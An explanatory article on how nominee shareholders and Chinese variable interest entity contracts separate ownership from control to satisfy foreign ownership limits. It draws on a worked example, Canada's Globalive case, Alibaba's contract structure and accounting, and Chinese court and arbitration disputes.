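# Nominee shareholders and variable interest entities: how legal limits on ownership are met on paper

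## Ownership limits and the difference between owning and controlling a company

An ownership limit is a legal rule on who may own a company, or on how much of it a given group may own. Some limits cap the share that an excluded group, usually foreigners, may hold. For example, a law may allow foreigners to own no more than 49% of an airline. Others reserve some or all of the ownership for a favoured group, such as a rule that only licensed doctors may own a medical practice. Many companies satisfy these rules on paper only. A person of the right nationality or profession appears in the company's records as the owner, while private contracts give control and profits to somebody else.

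Governments limit foreign ownership of ports and telephone networks because they worry that a foreign owner might act against them in a crisis. In broadcasting and newspapers the usual concern is culture, and in retail trade and farming it is the survival of local businesses. Limits on who may own a medical or legal practice are meant to keep outside investors from pushing doctors and lawyers to put revenue ahead of patients and clients. According to the OECD article *Global FDI restrictions rise for the first time since 2018* (2025), many governments in the 1970s and 1980s also restricted foreign investment to shelter young industries, protect jobs, keep part of the profits at home and obtain foreign technology.

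Most of them later loosened these rules, but the trend has stalled. On the OECD's index, where 0 means open and 1 means closed, the average across 104 economies rose slightly from 0.1186 in 2023 to 0.1193 in 2024, the first increase since 2018. Caps on foreign shareholding remain the most widespread barrier, especially in transport, media, telecommunications and agriculture. The OECD wants fewer of them because countries with lighter restrictions tend to attract more foreign investment. If that is right, a limit that companies meet only on paper may still deter some investors without giving local owners control.

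### What a limit can restrict

The simplest limit is a cap on shares. A cap on votes is looser, because a company can issue shares that carry a claim on profits but no vote, so foreigners can supply most of the money while locals keep most of the votes. Other rules require the owner to hold a certain nationality or a professional licence, and others reserve board seats or management posts. The OECD's *FDI Regulatory Restrictiveness Index* lists restrictions on key foreign personnel as one of four main kinds of barrier, alongside equity limits, official screening of investments and a category for other restrictions.

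One statute can combine several of these. Under section 16 of Canada's *Telecommunications Act* (1993), a telephone company counts as Canadian if Canadians fill at least 80% of its board seats and own at least 80% of its voting interests, and if non-Canadians do not "otherwise" control it. The first two conditions can be checked by counting seats and votes. The third exists because non-Canadians can control a company even when Canadians hold the required seats and votes.

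### The rights inside a share

Ownership and control can be separated because a share is a bundle of rights, and a contract can transfer most of them one at a time. According to Open Ownership, an organisation that works on company transparency, a company's share register contains at least the shareholders' names, the number of shares each holds, and the classes of share with their voting rights. It does not record promises a shareholder has made to someone else.

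The right to vote is the easiest ownership right to transfer. A shareholder can sign a proxy, which is a written authorization for another person to vote the shares, or agree to vote as instructed.

A company pays dividends out of what remains after it has paid its suppliers and lenders, so anyone who can set the price of its loans or service contracts can take the money before it reaches the shareholders.

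A shareholder can transfer control over the sale of its shares by granting a purchase option, which lets the holder buy the shares at a fixed price, or by agreeing to a drag-along right, which lets another shareholder force it to join in a sale.

Control over the board can also be separated from ownership. An agreement among shareholders may give a minority holder a fixed number of seats. A cruder method is to have a director sign an undated letter of resignation in advance. *Signatures for Sale* reports that when one of its researchers set up an English company through a commercial agent, the agent supplied a director along with such a letter. The researcher could dismiss her at any time, even retroactively, by filling in a date.

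The last means of running a company are physical and practical: its seal, licences and bank signing powers. Whoever holds these can often act for the company from day to day, and transferring them may only require handing over a few objects and a password.

### Registered owners, beneficial owners and nominees

When different people hold the rights attached to a share, "owner" can mean either the registered owner or the beneficial owner. The registered owner is the person named in the share register. The beneficial owner is the person who actually receives the profits from the shares or directs how the registered owner votes them. Usually they are the same person. When they differ, a registered owner who holds shares for someone else and follows that person's instructions is a nominee shareholder, and a person who holds a board seat on the same terms is a nominee director. A side agreement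 is any contract outside the company's public records that takes votes, profits or the right to sell away from the registered owner. Side agreements do not require a nominee in the strict sense. In China, for example, companies in closed sectors have signed away control through a set of contracts known as a variable interest entity structure, although their registered owners are often the founders themselves.

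Most nominee arrangements are probably lawful and harmless, according to *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman 2022), a study for the World Bank and the United Nations of how criminals hide behind companies. Stockbrokers routinely register clients' shares in their own names because trades then settle faster, and politicians place their investments with trustees to avoid conflicts of interest. Some nominees exist because of legal requirements. Australia and New Zealand require a company to have a director who lives in the country, so when Nielson and Sharman formed companies there, they had to find a local resident for the role, which in practice meant a nominee.

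The person who rents out a signature and knows nothing about the business is at the other end of what Nielson and Sharman call a continuum. The paperwork can look much the same at both ends. A broker's client and a foreign investor evading a cap may both have a nominee and a document that says whose shares these really are. The difference is that only the broker's client could lawfully have registered the shares in his own name.

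### A worked example

Suppose a country caps foreign ownership of ferry companies at 49%. Halden, a foreign shipping group, wants to own all of a local operator, Lakeside Ferries. Lakeside issues 1,000 shares at $1,000 each. Halden buys 490 and a local citizen, Ms Tamm, buys 510. Each share has one vote, so on the register she controls the company. Halden then signs four contracts.

The first is a loan. Ms Tamm does not have $510,000, so Halden lends it to her at 20% interest, or $102,000 a year. If she fails to pay, Halden can claim only against the shares, not her house or salary.

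Next she signs an irrevocable proxy over her 510 shares. Halden now casts all 1,000 votes and picks the whole board.

She also grants Halden an option to require her, at any time, to transfer the shares for $510,000, which goes straight to repaying the loan. Halden cannot name itself as the buyer because that would break the cap, but it can name any other citizen.

Finally, Lakeside, whose board Halden has chosen, agrees to pay 90% of its operating profit to Halden as a service fee for booking software, the brand and management advice.

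Suppose Lakeside makes $2,000,000 in a year before the fee, and leave tax aside:

| | Halden (49% of shares) | Ms Tamm (51% of shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Service fee | $1,800,000 | $0 |
| Dividends from the remaining $200,000 | $98,000 | $102,000 |
| Interest on the loan | +$102,000 | −$102,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $0 |

Without the contracts she would have received $1,020,000. The option likewise removes her share of the value of the business. If Lakeside becomes worth $10,000,000, an ordinary holder of 51% could hope for $5,100,000, while Ms Tamm only has her debt cancelled. She also risks little in a bad year. If profit halves, her dividend falls to $51,000 and she cannot cover the interest, but she can lose only a shareholding that was never worth anything to her. In practice Halden would pay her a modest sum for the use of her name.

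The contracts depend on one another. Without the proxy, Ms Tamm could elect a new board and have it fight the service fee. Without the fee, she would keep $918,000 a year after interest. Without the option, she could sell to a rival, or die and leave the shares to heirs with no connection to Halden. The loan makes her willing to sign the rest, because none of the money at stake is hers. Three of the four are ordinary business documents that thousands of honest companies sign, so an inspector who came across the loan or the service contract alone would have little reason to object.

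Halden runs the risk that a court will refuse to enforce the contracts because they defeat the cap, which would leave Ms Tamm with 510 real shares and votes. Nielson and Sharman describe the same danger for people who use nominee directors, who have a director's full legal powers whatever they have privately promised. After the former Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos died, the nominees who had held his embezzled wealth in Switzerland apparently kept control of much of it against his family's wishes.

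### Counting shares or looking for control

Officials can check Lakeside in two ways. The first is a formal test, which counts what the records show, such as shares, votes or the nationality of directors. Officials can confirm that Lakeside passes by reading the register, which takes a few minutes. The test is cheap to administer, and investors know in advance whether they will pass. Mondaq's *The International Comparative Legal Guide to Telecoms, Media, Internet Laws, Regulations 2016* calculates the Canadian ceiling as 46.67%, because foreigners may hold 20% of a carrier's votes directly and a third of the votes in the parent company that holds the other 80%. But a formal test cannot detect a side agreement.

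An actual-control test depends on who really makes the company's main decisions, whatever the records show. Halden would fail it if officials obtained the four contracts and read them together, but both steps are difficult. Official registers of beneficial owners can help, although *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), from the FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reports that countries do better when they combine several sources of information. Even with all the documents, someone has to judge how much influence amounts to control.

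That judgement proved difficult in Canada. In 2008 a new company, Globalive, bid $442,099,000 for 30 mobile spectrum licences. Its main backer was Orascom, an Egyptian telecommunications group. The industry ministry reviewed Globalive's ownership, found it Canadian and issued the licences in March 2009. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) then held its own review, partly in public, after a rival, Telus, asked for an open proceeding.

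The CRTC (2009) first checked the numerical requirements on votes and directors, which Globalive met. A holding company belonging to the Canadian businessman Anthony Lacavera had 66.68% of the votes in Globalive's parent, just over the two-thirds that the regulations require, and at least nine of eleven directors had to be Canadian. The regulator then turned to control in fact, which a 1993 airline ruling had defined as "the ongoing power or ability, whether exercised or not, to determine or decide" a company's strategy. Under that ruling, several arrangements can add up to control even if none would be enough alone.

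Orascom had 32.02% of the parent's votes but, through non-voting shares, 65.1% of its total equity. The regulator, the CRTC, had accepted foreign stakes of about that size before and did not think this one decisive by itself. Orascom had also lent or committed $508.4 million, at interest rates 12 to 18 percentage points above the interbank rate, while a company on Globalive's side had committed $400,000. Under a technical agreement, Orascom advised on network design and the choice of suppliers for a fixed fee, which was payable whether or not Globalive used the service. An Orascom affiliate owned the Wind brand. The CRTC (2009) named the equity, the technical agreement, the brand and the debt as particularly important when it announced its refusal.

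Six weeks later the federal cabinet overruled the regulator. York University's *But I Want to Play Too* (2011), a summary of the litigation, reports that the minister and the regulator had applied identical wording and reached opposite answers, and that the cabinet saw "avenues of influence" in Orascom's position but no control in fact. The Federal Court quashed the cabinet's decision in February 2011. According to Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, the judge objected that ministers had taken into account the wish to encourage foreign capital. Four months later, nearly three years after the auction, the Federal Court of Appeal restored the decision, holding in *Public Mobile Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2011) that the cabinet was free to weigh policy when it varied the regulator's ruling.

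The Globalive case is a strong example for critics of actual-control tests. The outcome depended on who was deciding and what else they cared about. Much of the argument against Globalive came from Bell, Rogers and Telus, the incumbents it meant to compete with, which had good reason both to read its contracts closely and to exaggerate what they found.

The review did change the contracts. Before the regulator ruled, Globalive had removed Orascom's right to force Lacavera's company into a sale, along with loan terms that barred Globalive from spending more than $10 million on capital projects without Orascom's consent. It had also enlarged the board and raised the sums above which Orascom could veto a decision. Lacavera's share of the parent's votes stayed at 66.68% throughout, so a test based only on votes would have given officials no reason to ask for these changes.

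## China: how contracts replace shares in a variable interest entity

The contracts between Halden and Ms Tamm closely resemble a set that Chinese internet companies have signed since 2000. In the Chinese version, the foreign group is a holding company that the founders of the local business registered abroad so that foreigners could buy shares in it.

China publishes its limits on foreign ownership in a negative list of industries that foreigners may not enter or may enter only on conditions. The 2024 edition bars foreign investors from industries including online news, online publishing, online video, compulsory schooling and several kinds of mapmaking. It caps foreign ownership at 50% in most value-added telecommunications services, the category under which China licenses commercial websites. E-commerce is exempt from the cap, but few large internet groups do only e-commerce. Alibaba (2026),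 the annual report of the shopping and cloud-computing group, mentions licences for telecommunications services, online video, cultural content, publishing and mapmaking.

In the late 1990s Chinese internet companies had few ways to raise money at home. A company needed three years of profits to list on a Chinese exchange, and most internet companies were losing money. Banks preferred to lend to state-owned firms, or to borrowers who could offer land or machinery as security. American venture funds were willing to finance loss-making start-ups, but they expected to sell their shares within a few years, usually through a listing on Nasdaq. They had no right to own shares in Chinese internet companies, so they would have had none to sell.

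Sina, which ran a Chinese news portal, got around the limits on foreign ownership when it listed on Nasdaq in 2000. A Cayman Islands company sold the shares to Americans. A separate Chinese company, owned by Chinese citizens, held the licensed website business, and contracts passed its income to the Sina group. *Recent Developments in the Use of Variable Interest Entities*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, traces the VIE structure to this listing. Most of China's large internet companies later copied the structure, and operators of private schools used it to list in Hong Kong.

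### How many companies use the structure

Estimates of how many Chinese companies listed in the United States use a VIE are rough. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capital Markets and China* (2024), drawing on a review of company filings, reports that two-thirds of them do. The Congressional Research Service (2021) published the same fraction more than three years earlier, so the 2024 figure may not be a fresh count.

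The total number of listed companies is better established. In its survey *China Transactions Insights* (2026), the financial adviser Kroll counted 245 China-based companies trading on the main American exchanges on 31 March 2026, with a combined market value of $866 billion. Two-thirds of that total is about 163 companies. A year earlier, a US congressional commission had counted 286 Chinese companies worth $1.1 trillion, according to FRT's *Chinese ADR Class Actions*.

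The six most valuable companies on Kroll's list, Alibaba, PDD, NetEase, JD.com, Baidu and Trip.com, all use VIEs. Together they were worth about $605 billion, or 70% of the $866 billion total. Two-thirds of the total would be too low an estimate for companies that use VIEs, because the largest companies are the most likely to use them. The $605 billion is a minimum for American exchanges, and it leaves out Tencent, whose main listing is in Hong Kong. It also counts the whole value of each group, although some do most of their business outside their VIEs.

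New overseas listings of companies with VIEs have become uncommon. According to Chambers' *Private Equity 2025* (2025), a legal guide, China's securities regulator cleared 28 such companies to list abroad between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) also gives 28, out of 470 approvals since 2023, and reports only one approval in 2026. The two counts are not quite consistent, but both are small.

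### From the stock exchange to the licence

Winston & Strawn, another law firm, describes the usual sequence in *Understanding China's Variable-Interest Entities* (2021). Each founder first registers a company in the British Virgin Islands, with the approval of China's foreign-exchange authority. These companies become the first shareholders of a Cayman Islands company, which sells shares to venture funds and eventually lists. Because the founders hold their shares through the British Virgin Islands companies, they do not have to change their registration in China each time a new investor joins.

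The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in Hong Kong, because dividends that leave mainland China through Hong Kong can qualify for a lower tax rate. The Hong Kong company then forms a wholly foreign-owned enterprise, or WFOE, in mainland China. Every link up to this point is ordinary share ownership, so the foreign shareholders at the top indirectly own both the Hong Kong company and the WFOE.

The foreign investors' chain of ownership ends at the wholly foreign-owned enterprise (WFOE). Chinese citizens own the company that holds the licences, and contracts tie that company to the WFOE. Strictly speaking, only the company with the licences is the VIE, although people often use the term for the whole arrangement.

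Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, follows this pattern. Alibaba Group Holding Limited, a Cayman Islands company, trades in New York and Hong Kong. New York investors hold it through American depositary shares, each representing eight ordinary shares. Below the listed company are another Cayman company, a Hong Kong company and a WFOE, Taobao (China) Software, which provides Taobao with software and technology services. The VIE is Zhejiang Taobao Network.

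When Alibaba listed in New York in 2014, its founder Jack Ma held most of the shares in its main VIEs and Simon Xie, another founder, held the rest. Alibaba has since restructured most of its VIEs so that individuals own them through several companies and partnerships. The registered owner is now typically a Chinese limited liability company. Two Chinese partnerships each own half of that company, directly or indirectly, and the partners include a group of Alibaba managers who are Chinese citizens. For Zhejiang Taobao Network, the managers are Jessie Junfang Zheng, Xiaofeng Shao, Zeming Wu and Fang Jiang.

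Alibaba says it made the change to depend less on particular people and to limit the trouble an owner's death could cause. Because a company holds the shares and the individuals are spread across partnerships, Alibaba can replace one manager without changing the VIE's share register. The new owners are also closer to nominee shareholders than Ma was, since their interests come with their positions at Alibaba.

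### The five contracts

Alibaba uses five kinds of contract between the WFOE, the VIE and the VIE's owners. All but the share pledge have counterparts in the ferry example.

Under the loan agreement, the WFOE lends the owners capital that they may spend only on acquiring the VIE or on business purposes the WFOE has agreed to. In return, they promise not to sell the VIE's shares, business or main assets to anyone else. The WFOE can demand full repayment at any time, including when an owner breaks the agreement. If the owners repay early, the WFOE, or a buyer it names, can purchase their shares for the amount of the loan.

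The share pledge restricts the owners' right to sell. They pledge all their shares in the VIE as security for the loan and every other obligation under the contracts. Under Chinese law a share pledge takes effect only when the parties register it with the authorities, so this contract, unlike the others, leaves a public record. If the owners or the VIE default, the WFOE can have the shares auctioned or sold and collect from the proceeds before other creditors.

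This remedy yields money, which may not be what the WFOE needs. In an industry closed to foreign investors, the WFOE cannot keep the shares itself, and a sale to an unconnected Chinese buyer would leave Alibaba with cash but without the licence.

The exclusive purchase option gives the WFOE any rise in the value of the shares and the choice of who will own the VIE next. In the common version, the WFOE may buy the owners' shares at any time for the lowest price that Chinese law permits, or name another buyer. Alibaba reaches the same result in two steps. The WFOE can require the VIE to cancel the owners' capital in return for what they paid in, or the legal minimum if that is higher. The WFOE, or someone it names, can then subscribe for new capital on similar terms.

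The owners must hand over any dividends and anything they receive above their original contribution. Like Halden, Alibaba can choose a new registered owner but cannot become one while the industry stays closed. If an owner refuses to give up the shares, the WFOE has to ask an arbitrator or a court in China to compel the transfer.

Under the proxy, each owner irrevocably authorises whomever the WFOE designates to exercise all the rights of a shareholder, including the rights to vote and to appoint directors. If an owner voted the shares anyway, that would be a breach and the WFOE could enforce the pledge, but it would probably still need a court or an arbitrator to undo the vote.

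Under the exclusive service agreement, the VIE agrees to buy certain services only from the WFOE, which proposes a fee that transfers substantially all of the VIE's profit. If the VIE stops paying, the WFOE has an ordinary debt claim, which the pledge also secures.

A service fee can get round limits that apply to owners of any nationality. Skadden gives the example of China Maple Leaf Educational Systems, a school operator that listed in Hong Kong. Its schools had given up the right to pay profits to their owners and in exchange were generally eligible for exemption from profits tax. Even if the listed company had owned the schools outright, it could have taken money out of them only through fees.

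All five contracts fall under Chinese law, and disputes go to arbitrators or courts in China. Alibaba acknowledges that no Chinese court has tested its contracts. Winston & Strawn warns that founders often set up the structure before outside investors arrive, so the founders' own lawyers may have written the contracts meant to bind the founders.

### Following 100 yuan of profit

Suppose a VIE makes a profit of 100 yuan before paying a service fee of 95 yuan. Both the VIE and the WFOE pay China's standard corporate income tax of 25%. The WFOE has no other costs and pays all its after-tax profit as a dividend to its Hong Kong parent. The parent qualifies for the 5% rate of withholding tax, which China deducts from dividends that leave the country. Value-added tax on the fee cancels out, and neither Hong Kong nor the Cayman Islands taxes the dividend.

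| Step | Yuan |
|---|---|
| VIE's profit before the fee | 100.00 |
| Service fee paid to the WFOE | 95.00 |
| Corporate income tax paid by the WFOE | −23.75 |
| Dividend from the WFOE to Hong Kong | 71.25 |
| Withholding tax at 5% | −3.56 |
| Amount that reaches the Cayman company | 67.69 |

The VIE pays 1.25 yuan of tax on the 5 yuan it kept, leaving 3.75 yuan. Chinese tax totals 28.56 yuan. If the Hong Kong company did not qualify for the lower rate, the withholding tax would be 10% and 64.13 yuan would reach the Cayman company. The foreign shareholders receive the money when the Cayman company pays a dividend, and their own countries may tax it again.

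Some of the cash may also be delayed or held back before it reaches shareholders. Chinese law requires a WFOE to put part of its profit into a reserve until the reserve equals half its registered capital, and currency controls can delay payments abroad. The Cayman company may also choose to keep the money. Alibaba's regular dividend for the year to March 2026 was $2.5 billion, compared with net income of $14.8 billion.

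The VIE can deduct the service fee from its taxable profit, so China taxes the same money fewer times. If the VIE instead paid no fee and distributed a profit of 100 yuan as a dividend, its individual Chinese owners would have to hand the money to the WFOE as the contracts require. The VIE would pay 25 yuan of tax, and the owners would owe 20% on the remaining 75, which leaves 60. The WFOE would probably have to treat that 60 as taxable income and would keep 45. After withholding tax, 42.75 yuan would reach the Cayman company.

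Tax officials have a reason to look at the fee when the two companies pay different tax rates. Some Chinese technology companies pay 15% instead of 25%. If the WFOE is one of them and the VIE is not, a fee of 95 yuan saves 9.50 yuan. If officials decided the services were worth nothing and disallowed the whole deduction, the VIE would owe another 23.75 yuan on income the WFOE had already declared. Alibaba lists scrutiny by the tax authorities among the risks of its structure.

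According to Alibaba's accounts, its major VIEs took in 119.6 billion yuan from outside customers in the year to March 2026, about 12% of the group's revenue. They paid 21.5 billion yuan in service fees, up from 11.7 billion two years earlier. Without those fees, they would have made an operating profit of about 21.3 billion yuan instead of a loss of 0.2 billion.

In the same year, other group companies also sent the major VIEs 72.5 billion yuan in loans and repayments, and the VIEs sent those companies 47.4 billion yuan in loans, repayments and fees.

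Most of Alibaba's profit does not pass through these contracts. Its own subsidiaries earn most of the revenue directly, while the VIEs mainly hold licences and the assets that foreigners may not own. Alibaba points out that this sets it apart from some of its peers, so the VIEs' 12% share of its revenue is a poor guide to other companies. That figure also understates how much Alibaba needs its VIEs, because the rest of the business needs their licences.

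### The accounting rule that followed Enron

The term "variable interest entity" comes from American accounting and is newer than the Chinese structure. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had hidden losses and debts in special-purpose entities, which are companies set up for a single transaction or project. At the time, a company generally had to include another company in its accounts only if it held a majority of the other's votes, so Enron could control an entity and bear its risks but still leave it out by arranging for someone else to hold the shares.

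The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, responded in 2003 with an interpretation known as FIN 46, which it revised later that year. The rules are now part of ASC 810, a section of its code. Accountants apply them by answering two questions.

The first step is to determine whether the entity's shares are a reliable guide to who controls it. The entity is a VIE if its owners have put in too little money for it to finance itself without further support, or if the owners as a group lack the power to direct its main activities, do not bear its losses or have no claim on the remaining profits. A further provision covers entities whose voting rights have little substance.

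If the entity is a VIE, the accountants look for its primary beneficiary, the party that has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and that also stands to absorb significant losses or receive significant benefits. The primary beneficiary must consolidate the VIE, adding the VIE's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own accounts as if the VIE were a subsidiary.

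Alibaba's VIEs fit the description. In March 2026 the major ones had assets of 175.8 billion yuan and shareholders' equity of 1.3 billion, and they owed 104.7 billion to other companies in the group. The proxies give Alibaba's WFOEs the power to direct the VIEs, the loans expose the WFOEs to losses, and the service fees bring them the profits. The WFOEs are therefore the primary beneficiaries, and since Alibaba owns the WFOEs, the group's accounts include the VIEs.

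The consolidation rule was meant to make companies reveal the liabilities of entities they controlled but did not formally own. For Chinese groups, it also adds to their reported revenue the sales of companies that foreign investors are not allowed to own, an effect its drafters probably did not have in mind. Without consolidation, Alibaba would still report the service fees and loans, but its revenue would not include the 119.6 billion yuan that outside customers paid to its major VIEs.

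### Consolidation and Chinese law

American accountants look at who actually controls a VIE. The Chinese licence depends on formal ownership, so the shares must belong to Chinese citizens or to companies they own. Alibaba meets both tests with the same set of contracts. It reports to American investors that it directs the VIEs and benefits from their profits, while in China the VIEs hold their licences as Chinese-owned companies.

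The American test does not settle whether the contracts are lawful in China. Accountants' judgment of who has power and who bears the risks depends on the contracts being enforceable, and for that they rely on Chinese lawyers. Alibaba's law firm, Fangda Partners, has given the opinion that the ownership structures break no current Chinese law and that the contracts are valid and binding. It has also advised that there are "substantial uncertainties" about how officials and courts will interpret the rules, and that they may reach the opposite conclusion.

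Alibaba warns that it could have to give up its interests in the VIEs and would then no longer consolidate them in its accounts. The Congressional Research Service concludes that VIE arrangements have "no definitive legal standing in China".

In March 2026 Republican and Democratic US senators, led by the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. They argued that investors "sometimes unknowingly" buy shares in an offshore shell company with weak contractual claims on the Chinese business. They asked the regulator to examine whether those investors have meaningful legal recourse and whether companies disclose the risks clearly enough.

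Companies disclose these arrangements. Alibaba states on the first page of the main text of its annual report that its shareholders own no equity in the VIEs and may never do so. Some of these groups also own substantial assets outside their VIEs. If Alibaba's contracts failed, its shareholders would still own the Cayman company and, through it, the WFOEs and the other subsidiaries that hold most of the group's assets, but the group would lose control of the companies whose licences allow its websites to operate. Shareholders in a group that keeps most of its business inside its VIEs would have far less left.

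## China: who holds control when a variable interest entity is disputed

When a VIE's registered owner stops cooperating and the WFOE takes him to a Chinese court or arbitrator, he can argue that the contracts are illegal because they exist to get round an ownership limit. If the tribunal agrees, he keeps the shares and control of the company that holds the licences.

Rulings on who controls a disputed VIE are scarce, partly because most owners are founders who gain more by cooperating, and partly because arbitration in China is generally confidential. Lawyers have looked for guidance in four disputes decided between 2010 and 2016. Only the GigaMedia arbitration directly tested whether VIE contracts bind the people who sign them.

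### Chinachem's shares in Minsheng Bank

In 1995 Chinachem Financial Services, a Hong Kong company, wanted to invest in Minsheng, a mainland Chinese bank, but China did not then allow foreign investment in banking. Chinachem lent about $11 million to a mainland firm, China Small and Medium Enterprise Investment (China SME), which bought the shares in its own name. Han Kun Law Offices' *Legal Analysis on Recent Rulings related to VIE Structure* (2013) describes the terms, which made China SME a nominee shareholder in the strict sense. China SME held the shares on Chinachem's behalf, voted as Chinachem instructed and filled a seat on the bank's board. The interest on the loans equalled the dividends on the shares, so Minsheng's dividends went to Chinachem.

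The two companies soon disputed who owned the shares, and the case spent 12 years in the courts. By the time China's Supreme People's Court ruled in October 2012, the 6.5% stake was worth about $700 million, according to Morrison & Foerster's *China VIEs* (2013). The court found that the parties had set out to evade the limit on foreign investment. It declared the agreements void under Article 52 of the Contract Law, which invalidated contracts that hid an illegal purpose behind a lawful form, and held that the shares belonged to China SME. A new Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in 2021.

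Because both companies were at fault for entering into an invalid agreement, the court ordered China SME to return Chinachem's original investment and pay it 40% of the shares' market value and 40% of the 595 million yuan in dividends. With the shares valued at $700 million, China SME, the nominee, kept a gain of roughly $410 million and 357 million yuan in dividends on shares it had bought with Chinachem's money.

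Han Kun told its clients that Chinachem's arrangement differed from a VIE, although some commentators read the decision as a verdict on VIEs. Under Chinachem's agreements, China SME expressly held the shares for Chinachem, whereas the owners of a VIE hold the shares as their own and only grant the WFOE rights over them. Chinachem took its profit as interest, whereas a WFOE charges for services it may lawfully sell. Chinachem also signed directly from outside the mainland and never registered its pledge over the shares.

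Most of these differences are in how the contracts are drafted. In both arrangements, a foreigner supplies money, directs the votes and collects the profits in an industry closed to foreigners. Morrison & Foerster thought the court's main objection was that the parties had deliberately broken banking rules, but people who set up a VIE also know which rules they are avoiding.

### GigaMedia and its games business

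GigaMedia, a Singaporean company listed on Nasdaq, controlled T2CN, which ran online games in China through a VIE. In July 2010 a dispute broke out after GigaMedia's board voted to replace one of T2CN's founders as head of the Chinese operations. The founder tried to regain control of the operating company by arguing that the VIE contracts were invalid. *Alibaba* (Fried and Kamar, 2021), a study of who controls the shopping group, reports that he had also taken the operating company's business licence and financial documents, which paralysed the business.

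Arbitrators in Shanghai accepted his argument. They found that the structure existed to let the WFOE, which had no licence to run online games, take part in the business and collect its returns. They declared the contracts void on the same ground that the Supreme People's Court later used against Chinachem. Han Kun dates two related awards to 2010 and 2011.

Neither award is public, so every account of the reasoning is second-hand. The awards also came from an industry with a rule that few other closed industries had. In September 2010 the publishing regulator had issued Circular 13, which forbade foreigners to control online games through contracts. Han Kun notes that a court may void a contract for breaking a law or a State Council regulation, but not merely for breaking an agency's circular. It reports that the circular strongly influenced the arbitrators, although they did not cite it.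 Other regulators never joined the ban, and by 2013 nobody was actively enforcing it.

GigaMedia eventually settled with the founder and sold its ownership of the WFOE. Fried and Kamar attribute this to fear that a court would declare the contracts illegal, although they also report that the arbitrators had already done so in at least one award. Either way, the founder was in a strong position from the start, because GigaMedia could not run the games without the papers he had taken.

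### Ambow and its schools

In 2009 Changsha Yaxing, a property developer, sold 70% of a kindergarten and a primary school to a company called Ambow. Ambow was the VIE of a Cayman Islands education group, under loan, service, option and proxy contracts much like Alibaba's. Yaxing later sued to undo the sale. It argued that foreigners could not invest in compulsory schooling and that Ambow was only a front for a foreign owner.

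The Supreme People's Court upheld the sale in 2016. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the court treated Ambow as a Chinese company because its shareholders were Chinese and the authorities had registered it as one. The court found that this was not changed by the foreign source of the shareholders' money or the proxy they had given the WFOE. It applied a formal test to ownership and declined to look for actual control.

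The court also held that breaching the ban on foreign investment in schools could not void a contract, because the ban came from ministries and only rules made by the legislature or the State Council could have that effect. One State Council regulation did cover foreign involvement in schools, but the court deferred to the education ministry's view that control through contracts was not direct involvement in running a school.

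The court said it would not rule on the VIE contracts because Yaxing and Ambow had not disputed them. It also urged the education ministry to supervise foreign control of schools in practice and punish it where necessary. Some lawyers hoped that the judgment had legalised VIEs, but Pillsbury disagreed.

Paul Gillis, who writes the ChinaAccountingBlog, described the same limit in a post that China Herald reprinted. The ruling protects a VIE's dealings with outsiders, such as the purchase of a school, but does not cover the contracts between the WFOE and the VIE's shareholders, which investors depend on. Gillis and Pillsbury differ over the ministry's role. According to Gillis, officials acknowledged that Ambow was a conventional VIE and gave no opinion on whether that was legal.

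The judgment is hard to reconcile with Chinachem, where the same court had cited regulations from the central bank and the banking regulator. One of its grounds has also weakened since. Pillsbury warned that the court could void VIE contracts more easily once the ownership limits had a higher legal source than a ministry. Since 2020 the Foreign Investment Law, an act of the national legislature, has barred foreigners from the prohibited industries, so someone challenging a VIE can now cite a statute. But that law does not mention VIEs. Chinese courts also need not follow earlier judgments unless the Supreme People's Court has published them as guiding cases.

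### Starr's awards in Fuzhou

In January 2010 Starr, an American-linked investor acting through a Cayman company, bought shares in China MediaExpress, a Chinese group that had gone public in the United States the year before. Starr then discovered that Cheng Zheng, a shareholder and the legal representative of two related Chinese companies, had taken part in secret dealings that broke the investment agreements. In December 2012 arbitrators in Hong Kong ordered Cheng and three companies to compensate Starr.

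Starr asked a court in Fuzhou, on the mainland, to enforce the awards. Cheng's side argued that the VIE structure behind the investment broke Chinese law and that enforcement would harm the "public interest of the Mainland", which is a ground for refusing to enforce a Hong Kong award. It also objected to the choice of American law and to a clause that adjusted the price of the investment if the company missed its financial targets.

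The Fuzhou court enforced the awards in November 2014. Wolters Kluwer's *Chinese Court Enforces HKIAC Awards Despite Alleged Violations of PRC Regulations* reports the court's two reasons, that making people keep their agreements served the public interest and that a breach of the regulations on VIEs did not necessarily harm it. The court looked at the consequences of enforcement and did not decide whether the structure was lawful.

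The decision helps investors because it shows that an insider cannot always escape damages by arguing that his own structure is illegal. But it awarded Starr money, not control of a company. Starr also had agreements that let it take Cheng personally to arbitration in Hong Kong, whereas someone who buys shares on an American exchange has no contract with the founder.

In the GigaMedia, Ambow and Starr cases, the side that called the structure illegal had earlier done business through it or with it. The insiders of a VIE can wait until a dispute begins to argue that the structure is illegal.

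### How Alipay left Alibaba

The best-known loss of a business from a VIE is that of Alipay, and the dispute over it never reached a judgment. Alipay, the payment service that grew alongside Alibaba's shopping sites, belonged to one of Alibaba's VIEs, in which Jack Ma owned 80% of the shares. Yahoo and SoftBank, two of Alibaba's major shareholders, shared in Alipay's value through their holdings in Alibaba.

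In 2010 China's central bank indicated that online payment services would need a licence and that only Chinese-owned companies would get one. In 2011 it faxed Alipay to ask whether the company had a VIE arrangement with any foreign investor. Ma then ended the contracts, leaving him and the VIE's other owner with Alipay, which was worth around $5 billion. Yahoo and SoftBank complained that nobody had notified them.

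It is still unclear whether Ma had to do this. He could cite the licensing rule, and without a licence Alipay would have been worth little to anyone. Fried and Kamar note that the fax may or may not have meant that Alipay would lose its licence if it were controlled through a VIE. They say Ma arguably used the rule as an opportunity to renegotiate.

Yahoo and SoftBank had poor options. In a Chinese court, they would have had to seek the return of foreign control over a payment company just after the central bank had asked whether such control existed. If the court had declared the contracts void, the ruling might also have endangered the VIEs that held Alibaba's other licences. An American judgment would have been hard to enforce because Alipay and its owners were in China.

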